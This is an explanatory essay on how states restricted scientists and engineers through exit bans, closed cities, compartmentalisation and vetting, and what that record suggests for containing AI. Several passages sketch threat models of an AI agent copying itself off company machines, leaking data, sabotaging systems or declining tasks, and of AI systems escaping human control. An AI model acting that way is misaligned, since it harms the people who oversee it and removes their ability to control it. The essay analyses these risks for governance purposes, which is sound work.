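# Historical controls on highly capable people as precedent for containing AI

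## What states controlled and why the comparison with AI is made

Governments have often treated people as security risks because of what they knew how to do. During the Second World War and the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and other states restricted physicists, engineers, cryptographers and others whose knowledge could help an enemy build a weapon or read a secret message. Officials decided who could do the work, where those people lived, whether they could travel and what they could publish. Most of them had committed no offence.

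In 2026 China began to apply such measures to AI researchers, and the United States was considering it. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that top AI staff at private Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before they travel abroad. China had long limited the travel of nuclear scientists, university researchers and staff of state companies, according to the Korean news report *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, is considering a rule that people in AI companies hold a security clearance (official permission, given after an investigation, to see secret information) before they do sensitive work on cryptography. The agency may also demand a first look at any significant code-breaking result, according to *US NSA weighing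 restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report. AI systems have become good at finding weaknesses in encryption, and one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

Other writers compare the AI system itself to the restricted expert. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction) may hold passwords, read confidential files and change the code that a company runs on, much as a trusted employee does. These writers suggest that if an agent is as capable as an expert, the old ways of containing experts might work on it too. Containment here means limiting what a capable person or system can access, send out or do, whatever their intentions.

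### What states feared from an expert

Nearly all the historical controls answer one of four fears: that the expert would leave, tell, sabotage, or refuse to work.

The bluntest way to keep experts from taking their skills to a rival is an exit ban, an order or rule that stops a person from leaving the country. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that a broad Chinese ban took effect on 15 September 2026 and covers people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security. The Soviet Union built closed cities, settlements around secret facilities that people could enter, leave or live in only with a permit. When the Soviet state collapsed and could no longer hold its weapons scientists, foreign governments tried paying them to stay.

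People can pass on knowledge without travelling, so states also controlled information. *We've Been Here Before*, by the historians Aidinoff and Kaiser, describes the precautions used in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, which included most of the standard ones. The FBI and military intelligence checked researchers' backgrounds. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, imposed compartmentalisation, so that each person got only the information their task required. After the war Congress went further with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made whole categories of nuclear information "born secret", meaning classified by default until officials reviewed and released them. Governments later required licences for sharing technical knowledge with foreigners and imposed secrecy orders on inventions.

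Walls and censors do little against sabotage, because the saboteur is an insider, someone with legitimate access who could misuse it. States responded by monitoring people after letting them in. For the most dangerous acts, they used a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to be present or to agree.

Refusal differs from leaving or disclosing secrets because here the state wants something from the expert. It cannot extract a design from a physicist who will not think about the problem. Soviet police put arrested engineers to work in prison laboratories, but governments more often offered pay, housing and prestige. Throughout the record, measures to stop experts from leaving or disclosing secrets also make the work less attractive, and sometimes impossible. Geo News reports that AI researchers and cryptographers already resent the pause the NSA asked for, and that the government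 may classify some foreign cryptographers' own work so that they can no longer read it.

### Why the person mattered more than the document

States took such trouble over people because much of what an expert knows can't be locked in a safe. It is tacit knowledge, skill learned by practice and from colleagues that nobody can fully write down. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) credits the idea to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. By then, the sociologist Harry Collins had been studying tacit knowledge in physics laboratories for three decades.

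Collins's first case was the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory got it working early in 1968 and kept it secret for two years, then announced it, published papers and let visitors in. The equipment was cheap, and anyone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he interviewed staff at seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and at the North American laboratories that had passed the technique on. He met nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that got it working had learned through visits and telephone calls, or by taking on someone from a laboratory that already had one.

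Much later, in a 2021 *Q&A* in Physics Today, Collins gave a simple reason for many of the failures. The circuit diagram shows a large capacitor connected to the top electrode, and people working from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench. The lead up to the electrode was then too long, which gave it too much inductance (opposition to a change in current), and the laser did not fire. People who had visited a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and built one.

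The experts could not simply have put this into the paper, because they often did not know what mattered. One scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that only long experience let him see that another group's laser depended on the inductance of a transformer, which people then thought insignificant. Hiring one member of staff might therefore work for a rival even when stealing every document did not.

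How long such a barrier lasts varies. Western laboratories took twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement on sapphire, which Collins attributes partly to missing tacit knowledge. With the laser, one article already gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers by 1974, though an American group that set out to follow it still began by telephoning the authors. Some of the apparent skill also turned out to be unnecessary. One laboratory gave up on machining its electrodes to the prescribed curve, and another used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success. Whether weapons programmes depend as much on tacit knowledge is a separate question, which researchers have studied directly.

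### How to tell whether a control worked

Whether a control succeeded depends largely on whether it was meant to prevent a loss or to delay it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, reports that after 1945 some American policymakers believed they could keep a monopoly on nuclear weapons indefinitely, or at least for the foreseeable future. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, so secrecy had preserved the monopoly for only about four years. Secrecy may have delayed the Soviet bomb, but it is unclear by how much, since Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and Soviet physicists could in time have reached the same result by their own research. Measuring the delay would require knowing when the Soviet test would have come had the Americans kept no secrets. For every control in this history,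 it is similarly unknown what would have happened without it.

Old forecasts are poor evidence of what would have happened without controls. President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s; ten have ever acquired them, including South Africa, which gave its arsenal up. The difference doesn't show how much secrecy achieved, because Kennedy's figure was a guess and treaties, inspections and limits on the trade in uranium and plutonium operated in the same decades. The laser provides unusually good evidence of what other laboratories could do on their own while a design was kept secret. While the Canadians were keeping quiet, a British government laboratory and a French one were, by Collins's account, at most six months behind them on the more advanced design, apparently through their own efforts, though neither seems to have thought of the simpler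 one.

Secrecy can also backfire. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount that Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists noticed such papers disappearing from the *Physical Review*, took this as confirmation of their suspicions, and pressed their government harder to take fission seriously.

A control can delay access considerably on average and still fail to stop the people it was meant to stop. Vermeer judges that American export restrictions very probably limited the spread of strong encryption around the world, yet motivated users still obtained it, and they were perhaps the people who most worried the security agencies.

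Delay can also shrink a country's technical lead. A Reuters source said that the cryptography pause had set Anthropic, one of the leading American AI companies, back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that general lead carries over to cryptography and Chinese laboratories have kept working, neither of which is certain, the pause has used up more than half of it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian, quoted by Geo News, thinks the whole effort is doomed because foreign companies will do the research that Americans are not allowed to do.

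The evidence on failures is also biased, because historians can count only the failures that someone detected, and undetected leaks make a control look more effective than it was. The Manhattan Project's security looked much better before February 1946, when the public learned that Soviet agents had spied at several of its sites. This came out after a Soviet cipher clerk defected, and without his defection the project might have kept its reputation for years. Successes mostly leave no trace, since a scientist whom an exit ban kept from defecting looks just like one who never wanted to leave. A long list of captured spies could mean careless vetting or a diligent search. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) stated that the small number of known AI insiders was no surprise, since nobody was actively looking for them.

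### Restricting the builders and restricting the agent

The history applies fairly directly to border controls on AI engineers, because these also restrict human beings. The main difference is that states designed many of the earlier controls for government laboratories and their contractors, whereas the leading American AI companies are private and employ foreign experts around the world. Geo News reports that the NSA's proposals would require these companies to seek exemptions for those experts or limit key research to American staff.

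The precedent is much harder to apply when the restricted person is replaced by an AI agent. The four fears have counterparts, since an agent might copy itself to a machine outside the company, pass on confidential data, damage the systems it works on, or decline a task. Martin and Mercer, whose backgrounds are in personnel security and AI research, think some methods for managing human insiders will carry over. But the same controls may not work even where the risks are similar, because many of them relied on facts about people, such as having only one body and being afraid of prison.

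Tacit knowledge is harder to copy from a person than from an AI model. Copying a laser builder's notebooks did not give anyone the builder's skill. An AI model's skill, including whatever no engineer could put into words, lies in its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so whoever copies the weights has the model. Guarding the expert and guarding the document are therefore the same task for an AI system. The engineers who trained it are still like the laser builder to the extent that their craft is hard to write down, so a state could lose a model without losing the ability to make the next one, or the reverse.

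Governments and companies may try both kinds of restriction at once. The NSA's proposals would vet people in the industry and limit what commercial users can get AI systems to find. OpenAI and Anthropic say they have restricted their internal models as well as their public ones. The record of security clearances is relevant to the vetting, but it is little help in judging whether limits inside a model will hold.

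### Who argues from this history

RAND's study is the most systematic of the comparisons. Vermeer compared AI with four technologies that governments or scientists had tried to govern since 1945, and asked which features made them easier or harder to govern.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
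| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the 1970s, and the entry for Internet risks describes the Internet's early years. The last row matters most here. Nuclear controls came to centre on things that inspectors could monitor, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Vermeer calls efforts to hold back expertise "necessary but imperfect", and adds that when they failed the loss was irreversible. Encryption had no equivalent of uranium to monitor, and the controls on it mostly failed, while doing some harm to American software firms and to security. It is hard to tell from the nuclear record what restricting *people* achieved, because other things also kept the bomb from spreading.

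Vermeer thinks the choice among the four depends on what hardware dangerous AI needs. If it needs scarce hardware, nuclear governance may be a useful model. If ordinary computers are enough, he would look to genetic engineering and be wary of repeating the encryption controls. National-security strategists tend to be more decided. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject comparisons with electricity or the printing press in favour of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and they compare AI chips to uranium. Their strategy uses the precedent in both ways. They want AI companies to counter insider threats, and they count AI systems that escape human control as a threat to national security, alongside rival states and terrorists.

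Aidinoff and Kaiser warn against relying on a favourite episode, which in AI debates is usually the Manhattan Project or the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on conditions for resuming experiments with recombined DNA. Accounts of the conference differ. Vermeer describes it as a widely admired success that scientists achieved by reaching consensus among themselves, with lawyers, journalists and officials in the room. Aidinoff and Kaiser say the participants were almost all life scientists, and they credit much of the achievement to what happened afterwards. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, for example, a citizens' board held public meetings twice a week through the autumn of 1976, and the city then adopted rules that went beyond the federal ones.

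## Bans on leaving the country

An exit ban needs a list of people and someone who checks it, at the border or in the passport office. Russia's 1996 law, a well-documented example, lets the state stop people from leaving if they have had access to top-secret information and signed a contract accepting the limit. Their former employer reports on what they knew, and the passport office refuses them a travel passport. The ban ends on the date in the contract, at most five years after their last access, though an interagency commission can extend it to ten. They can challenge the ban before the commission or in court. These rules appear in *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the first judgment in which the European Court of Human Rights considered a travel ban that rested only on a person's knowledge of secrets.

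Governments have used different criteria to decide who may not leave the country. Britain based its bans on a person's trade, and the Soviet Union based them on what the person had learned at work. China's new technology rule is based on what the person has done.

| | Who may not leave | Who decides | How long | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1719–1824 | Artisans in protected trades | Customs officers and courts | No limit | Ordinary courts |
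| Soviet Union before 1991 | Anyone officials thought knew secrets | Visa office, on the employer's word | No fixed limit | No effective appeal |
| Russia since 1996 | People with past access to top-secret information | Passport office, on the employer's report | Five years, extendable to ten | Commission or court |
| China's technology rule, 2026 | People who break technology-export rules and may endanger security | Commerce ministry and other central departments | No term stated | Notice must name the remedies, with exceptions for secrecy |

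### Britain's artisans

Parliament passed the first general ban early in 1719 (1718 by the calendar then in use). French recruiters had been hiring British iron founders and watchmakers. The list of statutes in *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), compiled from Board of Trade records, includes later acts that covered the textile and metal trades and a 1799 act that punished people who enticed coal miners abroad.

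Recruiters faced the heavier penalties. An 1814 government notice, transcribed by Luddite Bicentenary (2014), listed a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison for a first offence, and a year for a second. Foreigners who recruited textile workers faced a £500 fine and a year in prison, according to Klein on History.com. According to a notice in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, an artisan already abroad lost nothing if he came home within six months of a warning from a British ambassador or consul. After that he could no longer inherit or buy land in Britain or receive a legacy, which was a weak threat to a young worker with nothing to inherit.

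Samuel Slater was one such worker. He had apprenticed in Derbyshire under Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered frames had transformed cotton spinning. In 1789, aged 21, Slater sailed for New York, concealing his trade and carrying no drawings. The Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown already owned spinning machines of Arkwright's type, but nobody there could get them to work properly. Slater had water-powered spinning running at Pawtucket by the end of 1790. Brown had lacked someone who had run such machines, a difficulty much like that of the laboratories that tried to build Collins's laser from a diagram.

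It is hard to establish how many others left, because artisans who emigrated illegally had reason to hide their occupation. Jeremy used American records for part of the answer, including the registers of British "enemy aliens" that United States marshals compiled during the War of 1812. He documented few artisans who lied on oath to get out, but one of them, a cutler named Samuel Mearbeck, wrote about it cheerfully to his mother from Boston in 1817. He said that customs officers there had asked how he got his tools out of England without swearing falsely, and that they laughed and wrote down his answer, a line from a satirical poem to the effect that the man who imposes an oath is the one who makes it.

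Jeremy concludes that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time, despite the officials' ingenuity. J. R. Harris's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* documents that France went on recruiting key workers throughout the 18th century. John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle, moved there in 1746 and, apart from a few visits home, stayed until he died in the winter of 1780–81, according to ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer*. Thomas Digges, an American who recruited textile workers in Britain and Ireland, went to jail repeatedly but kept recruiting. Klein reports that he printed 1,000 copies of Alexander Hamilton's report on American manufacturing and handed them out in the mill towns.

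The bans may still have caused a useful delay, but slow adoption abroad is poor evidence of one, because foreign manufacturers had other reasons to wait. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, an earlier study of the Philadelphia region, Jeremy found that markets, technical constraints, and government efforts to help or hinder all shaped what Americans adopted and when. The economic historian Rosenbloom argues that American manufacturers were also short of skilled labour and used machines and new forms of organisation in its place, which led them to techniques distinct from the British ones. Some of what the British law guarded may therefore have been of limited use to them.

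Parliament lifted the ban on artisans leaving the country in 1824, after a select committee had taken evidence, but it kept controls on exporting textile machinery until 1843. By then, some of the know-how had moved away from individual artisans. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post that summarises Jeremy's article, describes how it shifted to small specialised teams and then to machine tools, and how policy was slow to adapt. Smugglers evaded the machinery ban by loading heavy equipment at major ports, and they could buy insurance against discovery.

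### Soviet refusals and the judgments against Russia

The Soviet Union had the means of enforcement that Britain lacked. It guarded its borders, opened mail and required an exit visa for every journey abroad. People applying to emigrate needed papers from their employers and could lose their jobs for asking. Officials could then refuse because the applicant knew secrets, without saying which ones or how long they would stay secret. Alexander Lerner, a prominent specialist in cybernetics, applied to emigrate to Israel in 1971 and left in 1988.

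Some of these refusals had little to do with secrets. About 51,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1979 and fewer than 1,000 in 1984. Applicants can't have known that many more secrets after five years, but relations with the United States had collapsed. Still, the Soviet system was far better than the British one at physically keeping people in the country.

A 1991 law introduced written contracts and a right of appeal to the courts, and the 1996 law added the time limits. Arkadiy Bartik had worked since 1977 for Raduga, a state agency that designed rocket and space devices. He resigned on 20 August 1996, a day after the new law took effect and before anyone had asked him to sign the contract it required. Early in 1997 his father fell ill in Germany, but the passport office refused to let Bartik travel until 2001. The Russian courts considered only whether the documents he had once used were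 still secret, and Raduga's head of security told them that the documents were. When the ban ended, Bartik had been unable to go abroad for 24 years.

The European Court accepted that the ban had a basis in law and that national security was a legitimate aim. It then asked whether the ban was proportionate, meaning suited to its purpose and no harsher than that purpose required. The judges reasoned that in Soviet times the travel ban had been one part of a system that also censored letters and forbade unsupervised meetings with foreigners. Russia had since ended the censorship and the ban on meetings, so stopping private trips no longer protected secrets, because a person who wanted to pass them on could do it from home. The ban also applied regardless of why someone wanted to travel or for how long, so Russian courts could not consider a milder measure.

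The facts favoured the government more in *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011). Sergey Soltysyak was an army officer at the Baikonur launch site with top-secret knowledge of rocket tests. He had signed a contract accepting a possible five-year travel ban and had received a 20 per cent pay rise for it. The Court still found against Russia, reasoning that his consent did not make the ban effective, since he too could disclose what he knew without travelling. It dismissed the argument that foreign agents might abduct him as "mere conjecture", because nobody had assessed the risk in his case. By then Russia was the only Council of Europe member that still restricted private travel on these grounds, and the Western European members never had.

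This reasoning is convincing for secrets that could be sent in a letter, but less so for skill. An engineer who moves abroad and joins a rival's laboratory transfers far more than one who writes to it, and the judgments hardly address that possibility because both cases concerned private travel. Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine restricted permanent emigration by people who had known secrets, but did not restrict their private trips. This distinction is imperfect, since several of the laboratories that built Collins's laser had learned how from a visit. Bartik settled in the United States after he got his passport, so the ban may have delayed a departure that mattered to Russia, though nothing in the case suggests that he took secrets with him.

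The Court's rulings changed little in practice. When it decided *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), another case about long bans on people who had known secrets, Russia had still not amended the law. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022. Since then the state has softened the rule in one respect. Under a 2023 law people with restricted travel rights may leave for a close relative's death or for emergency medical treatment, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russians with access to state secrets ordered to notify FSB* (2024). Most other changes have gone the opposite way:

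- People with access to state secrets must give the FSB, the domestic security service, a month's notice of any trip abroad, the same outlet reports.
- Russians under a travel ban must hand in their passports within five days of learning of it, according to The Bell's *Russia to confiscate passports of military and security personnel*.
- Dismissed FSB staff may not leave for five years, whether or not they knew state secrets, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Bans Fired FSB Agents From Traveling Abroad* (2025).

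According to Odessa Journal, another law requires universities and research institutes to report planned projects with foreigners so that the FSB can check the projects for threats to national security. Russia is thus rebuilding some of its control over foreign contacts. The Court argued that a travel ban serves no purpose without such control.

### What isolation did to Soviet science

The judgments awarded Bartik and Soltysyak €3,000 each for the harm done to them. The harm to science was different in kind and harder to measure. Soviet officials would not let the mathematician Grigory Margulis go to Helsinki in 1978 to collect the Fields Medal, the highest honour in his subject. Many of his less famous colleagues never met the foreigners who worked on the same problems.

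The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran used the sudden end of this isolation as a natural experiment in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). They tracked mathematicians' publications, citations and workplaces before and after 1992. More than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, nearly a tenth of the total, and 336 of them settled in the United States. Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different fields, so the arrivals affected some Americans greatly and others hardly at all. Borjas and Doran measured how much each American's earlier work overlapped with Soviet research, then compared how output changed for those with more and less overlap.

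After the opening, output fell among the American mathematicians closest to the Soviet fields, who should have gained most if isolation had been depriving American mathematics of ideas. They became more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or to stop publishing, and less likely to write a paper of exceptional influence. The émigrés' own papers roughly filled the gap, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output in the United States had grown much. They attribute the Americans' decline to competition, since university posts and journal pages were limited and the newcomers took some of them. The result is weak evidence about what mathematics as a whole had lost in the decades before 1992, because a count of papers would not show whether an important theorem arrived ten years late.

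Other studies looked at ideas instead of jobs, and these do find that the opening made new knowledge available. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis compared subfields of theoretical mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strong with those where they had been weak. After 1990, researchers in the strong subfields cited more Soviet work, became more specialised and wrote in larger teams, as one would expect if they suddenly had much more to learn.

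Ina Ganguli's *Immigration and Ideas* (2015) bears most directly on exit bans. Ganguli paired Soviet-era articles by scientists who later moved to the United States with similar articles by scientists who did not. After an author moved, American citations to that author's old papers rose relative to the matched ones. The papers were already in print, so the author's arrival must have spread them in a way that publication had not. By keeping scientists at home, the Soviet state had apparently slowed the spread even of work it allowed them to publish. A government that wants to deny knowledge to a rival could count this as a success, but it also means that Soviet scientists got less recognition for harmless published work.

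None of these studies isolates the effect of the exit ban. Censorship, language barriers and restrictions on conferences had also separated Soviet scientists from those abroad. These barriers eased at about the same time as the ban, just as scientists' salaries collapsed.

### Qian Xuesen

The best-known exit ban on a single scientist was the US government's ban on Qian Xuesen. He came from China to study in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and advised the US military on rocketry during and after the Second World War. In June 1950 the Army withdrew his security clearance after the FBI accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. When he prepared to leave for China, customs officers seized his papers, and the immigration service detained him for two weeks and then confined him to the Los Angeles area. For a time the government had both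 ordered his deportation and forbidden him to leave. During the Korean War it used the same power to stop more than a hundred Chinese students with technical training from leaving.

The United States let Qian go in 1955, during talks in Geneva about Americans held in China. The next year he took charge of China's new missile research academy. China tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched a satellite in 1970. Dan Kimball, who as under secretary of the Navy had wanted to keep Qian in the country, later called his treatment the stupidest thing the United States had ever done. Many later accounts describe the episode as a security measure that backfired.

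That story combines two decisions with different effects. Withdrawing Qian's clearance probably did backfire, since he might well have stayed if the Army had left it alone. He had applied for American citizenship in 1949, and he announced his wish to leave only after he lost the right to do classified work. Iris Chang's biography, *Thread of the Silkworm*, found no good evidence that he had been a spy.

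If the United States had let Qian Xuesen sail in 1950, he would have reached China five years earlier, with fresh knowledge of secret American work. By 1955 that knowledge was old, and American rocketry had moved on considerably. The ban therefore achieved roughly the delay its supporters wanted. The argument against it is that those five years may have turned a man who was undecided about China into a committed servant of its government, although he had already packed to leave in 1950. An earlier arrival might also have brought China's first missile forward by much less than five years, because in 1950 the country was poor, newly at war in Korea and in no position to start a missile programme.

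Qian's contribution to the result is also uncertain. The Soviet Union supplied China with missiles, drawings and advisers in the late 1950s, and the first Chinese ballistic missile was a copy of a Soviet one. Several of the programme's other leading engineers had trained in America or Britain and gone home before anyone thought of stopping them. One of them, Ren Xinmin, took his doctorate at the University of Michigan and returned in 1949. Detaining one outstanding engineer could not have kept China from developing missiles, but it did give American negotiators something to trade in Geneva.

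### China's rules of 2026

China now has two kinds of travel control that bear on AI staff, and press reports often confuse them. The first is an approval requirement, which Bloomberg Law reported in May, citing anonymous sources. It covers start-up founders as well as researchers and executives, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026), but it is unclear whether people are listed because of their seniority or the nature of their work. The second is a set of exit rules in a published regulation, State Council Order 841, which has been in force since 15 September and does not mention AI.

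Article 4 of the order allows three kinds of exit ban on Chinese citizens, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The authorities can bar people from leaving for six months to three years if they have detained them for crossing the border illegally or obtaining travel documents by fraud. People who endanger national security by breaking the law abroad face a ban of the same length, starting from their return. The article sets no maximum length for bans on people who violate export controls or rules on technology trade, and so "may endanger" industrial or technological security.

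Commentators disagree about how far that last provision reaches. CISTEC, a Japanese centre on export controls, reads it in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) as a basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of a specific export law. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, argue that a ban requires a violation and that nobody may lose the right to travel merely because of their occupation or employer. The wording supports Song and Guan on the need for a violation, but the phrase "may endanger" allows officials to act before any harm occurs.

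If Song and Guan are right, the order cannot be the basis for a rule requiring AI staff at Alibaba or DeepSeek to ask permission before every trip. They point out that many public officials already need their organisation's approval to travel, and that this is legally separate from a ban enforced at the border. The AI approvals may work the same way, with an employer or government agency approving each trip and no formal ban for an engineer to appeal.

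People under a formal ban have somewhat more protection. The deciding authority must give them the facts, the reasons and the available remedies in writing, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Because the technology rule is itself about security, that exception could apply to a large share of the cases.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices online discussion, wrote that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary citizens with legitimate reasons to travel, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that such offences are easy to define vaguely and adjust later, and that outsiders will learn how China uses the power only from actual cases. BNN Bloomberg's *China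 imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese official, Shen Yu-chung, said the order gives legal cover to border practices that previously had none.

Shen's point fits the case of Manus, an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports for users. Its maker had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews in *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company that December. CISTEC notes that in March 2026, months before Order 841 was issued, the press reported that China had forbidden Manus's chief executive to leave the country. Nusca reports that the ban covered the company's co-founders, and that in April Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase. By August Manus was telling users that it would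 be independent again.

China enforced its decision about the company within months, even though the firm had moved abroad. It is hard to say how much the exit ban contributed, because China also gave Meta a direct order. Undoing the sale could not take back whatever Meta's engineers had learned from their new colleagues since December, and a copy of an AI model can leave a country even when its makers are barred from leaving.

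Exit bans may harm China by leading Chinese researchers to live abroad. Damien Ma, who directs the research centre Carnegie China, told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao that for keeping talent "carrots are more important than sticks". An exit ban holds only people who are in the country when it is imposed. China could stop Manus's co-founders from leaving because they were there at the time, and other Chinese founders who have moved abroad now have a reason not to visit.

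## Closed cities and divided knowledge

An exit ban alone leaves people free to write letters, use the telephone and talk to visitors, which is why the European Court thought Russia's ban ineffective. A closed site restricts those contacts too. Censors open the letters, and guards check everyone at the gate.

The United States set up a closed site at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1943 for the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union began building its own in 1946 and eventually had ten cities devoted to nuclear weapons. Both states also divided knowledge among the people working inside, though to very different degrees. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the American arrangements, and Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes the Soviet ones.

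| | Los Alamos, 1943–45 | Soviet nuclear cities, from 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | One fence around the town, another with alarms and floodlights around the laboratories | Double fences around the whole area, more around each plant, and a permit zone outside |
| Post and telephone | Censors read private letters; officers monitored some long-distance calls | Censors read all letters; no private calls to the outside |
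| Leaving | Emergencies only; from autumn 1944, local trips | At first almost only on business; by 1954, holidays with permission; from 1957, day passes for all |
| Knowledge inside | Scientists shared much of it | Most people knew only their own task |

### Groves, Oppenheimer and the colloquium

General Groves first wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory with its scientists in uniform. He dropped the idea because of objections from many of the people the laboratory's director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, was trying to recruit. The Army still ran the post around the laboratory. Residents could not vote, and counterintelligence officers listened to them in the hotels and bars of Santa Fe, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most breaches inside the fence were minor. Night patrols picked up about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock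 away.

Groves relied on compartmentalisation in the rest of the Manhattan Project. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, where factories made uranium and plutonium for the bombs, most workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). The historian Stanley Goldberg points out in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that Groves considered the scientists crucial but saw their work as one component among many. Tens of thousands of people were building and running factories without knowing what the factories were for, so Groves had some reason to think physicists could work the same way.

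Oppenheimer insisted that hard problems needed open discussion. He accepted tight controls on outside contact in return for fairly free talk inside Los Alamos. By June 1943, his rules gave people any written material that would help them work better and left conversation unregulated, though he urged them to think before they spoke. The laboratory also held a technical colloquium, soon weekly. Groves complained that it covered too much of the project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientific staff but not technicians. Groves still forbade any discussion of production schedules, or of engineering details from Oak Ridge and the Chicago laboratory that had built the first reactor, although Los Alamos needed that information.

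In a talk called *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at the laboratory, described how keeping workers ignorant had slowed them down. Young soldiers were running the laboratory's calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they began to work nights and invent better procedures. By Feynman's count, they solved nine problems in the next three months, compared with three in the nine months before. He told the story thirty years later to amuse an audience, so the figures may be rough.

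Feynman's more alarming example came from Oak Ridge. Army officers there knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and they thought the plant was safe because it would never hold that much in one place. Nobody had told them that a much smaller amount can start a chain reaction when dissolved in water. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed how casually workers handled tanks of uranium solution, and Feynman went to explain the danger. Oppenheimer had told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for safety unless the plant's staff knew how the process worked.

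Most of Groves's workers could not have revealed the project's purpose because they did not know it. At Los Alamos he gave up some of that protection and got a working bomb in less than three years. He seems to have thought the exchange worthwhile. "Speed of accomplishment was paramount," he recalled of his security decisions, as quoted in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

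### What Fuchs and Hall passed on

The project's counterintelligence agents investigated over 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). One agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to observe suspects. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk, but some involved no careless talk at all. When Protestant clergymen in the South began preaching about the devastating energy in uranium-235, agents traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Aftergood (2014) reports in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that the project's internal history, written in 1944, concluded that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out.

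At least two scientists at Los Alamos passed the design of the bomb to the Soviet Union, and neither knew about the other. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had arrived with the British delegation in 1944, handed over detailed information about the weapon. Theodore Hall, who had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist at the laboratory, supplied data on implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core with conventional explosives to set off the chain reaction. Soviet scientists could use Hall's material to confirm what Fuchs had told them.

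The fence did little to stop either man, because both could leave the site. Hall first approached Soviet intelligence while on leave in New York in 1944. Fuchs met his courier, Harry Gold, at his sister's home in Massachusetts and later in Santa Fe. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains on his blog Restricted Data that Gold was so important because security officers watched both weapons scientists and Soviet officials, so any meeting between them would have been conspicuous. Nobody was watching Gold, a chemist of unremarkable appearance.

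Oppenheimer's colloquium probably widened what Fuchs and Hall could learn, but both men worked on implosion, so they would have learned the most valuable part even under Groves's strictest rule. A third spy, the Army machinist David Greenglass, drew only crude sketches of the explosive charges. The compromise over the colloquium excluded technicians like him, but he also lacked the training to understand much of what he saw.

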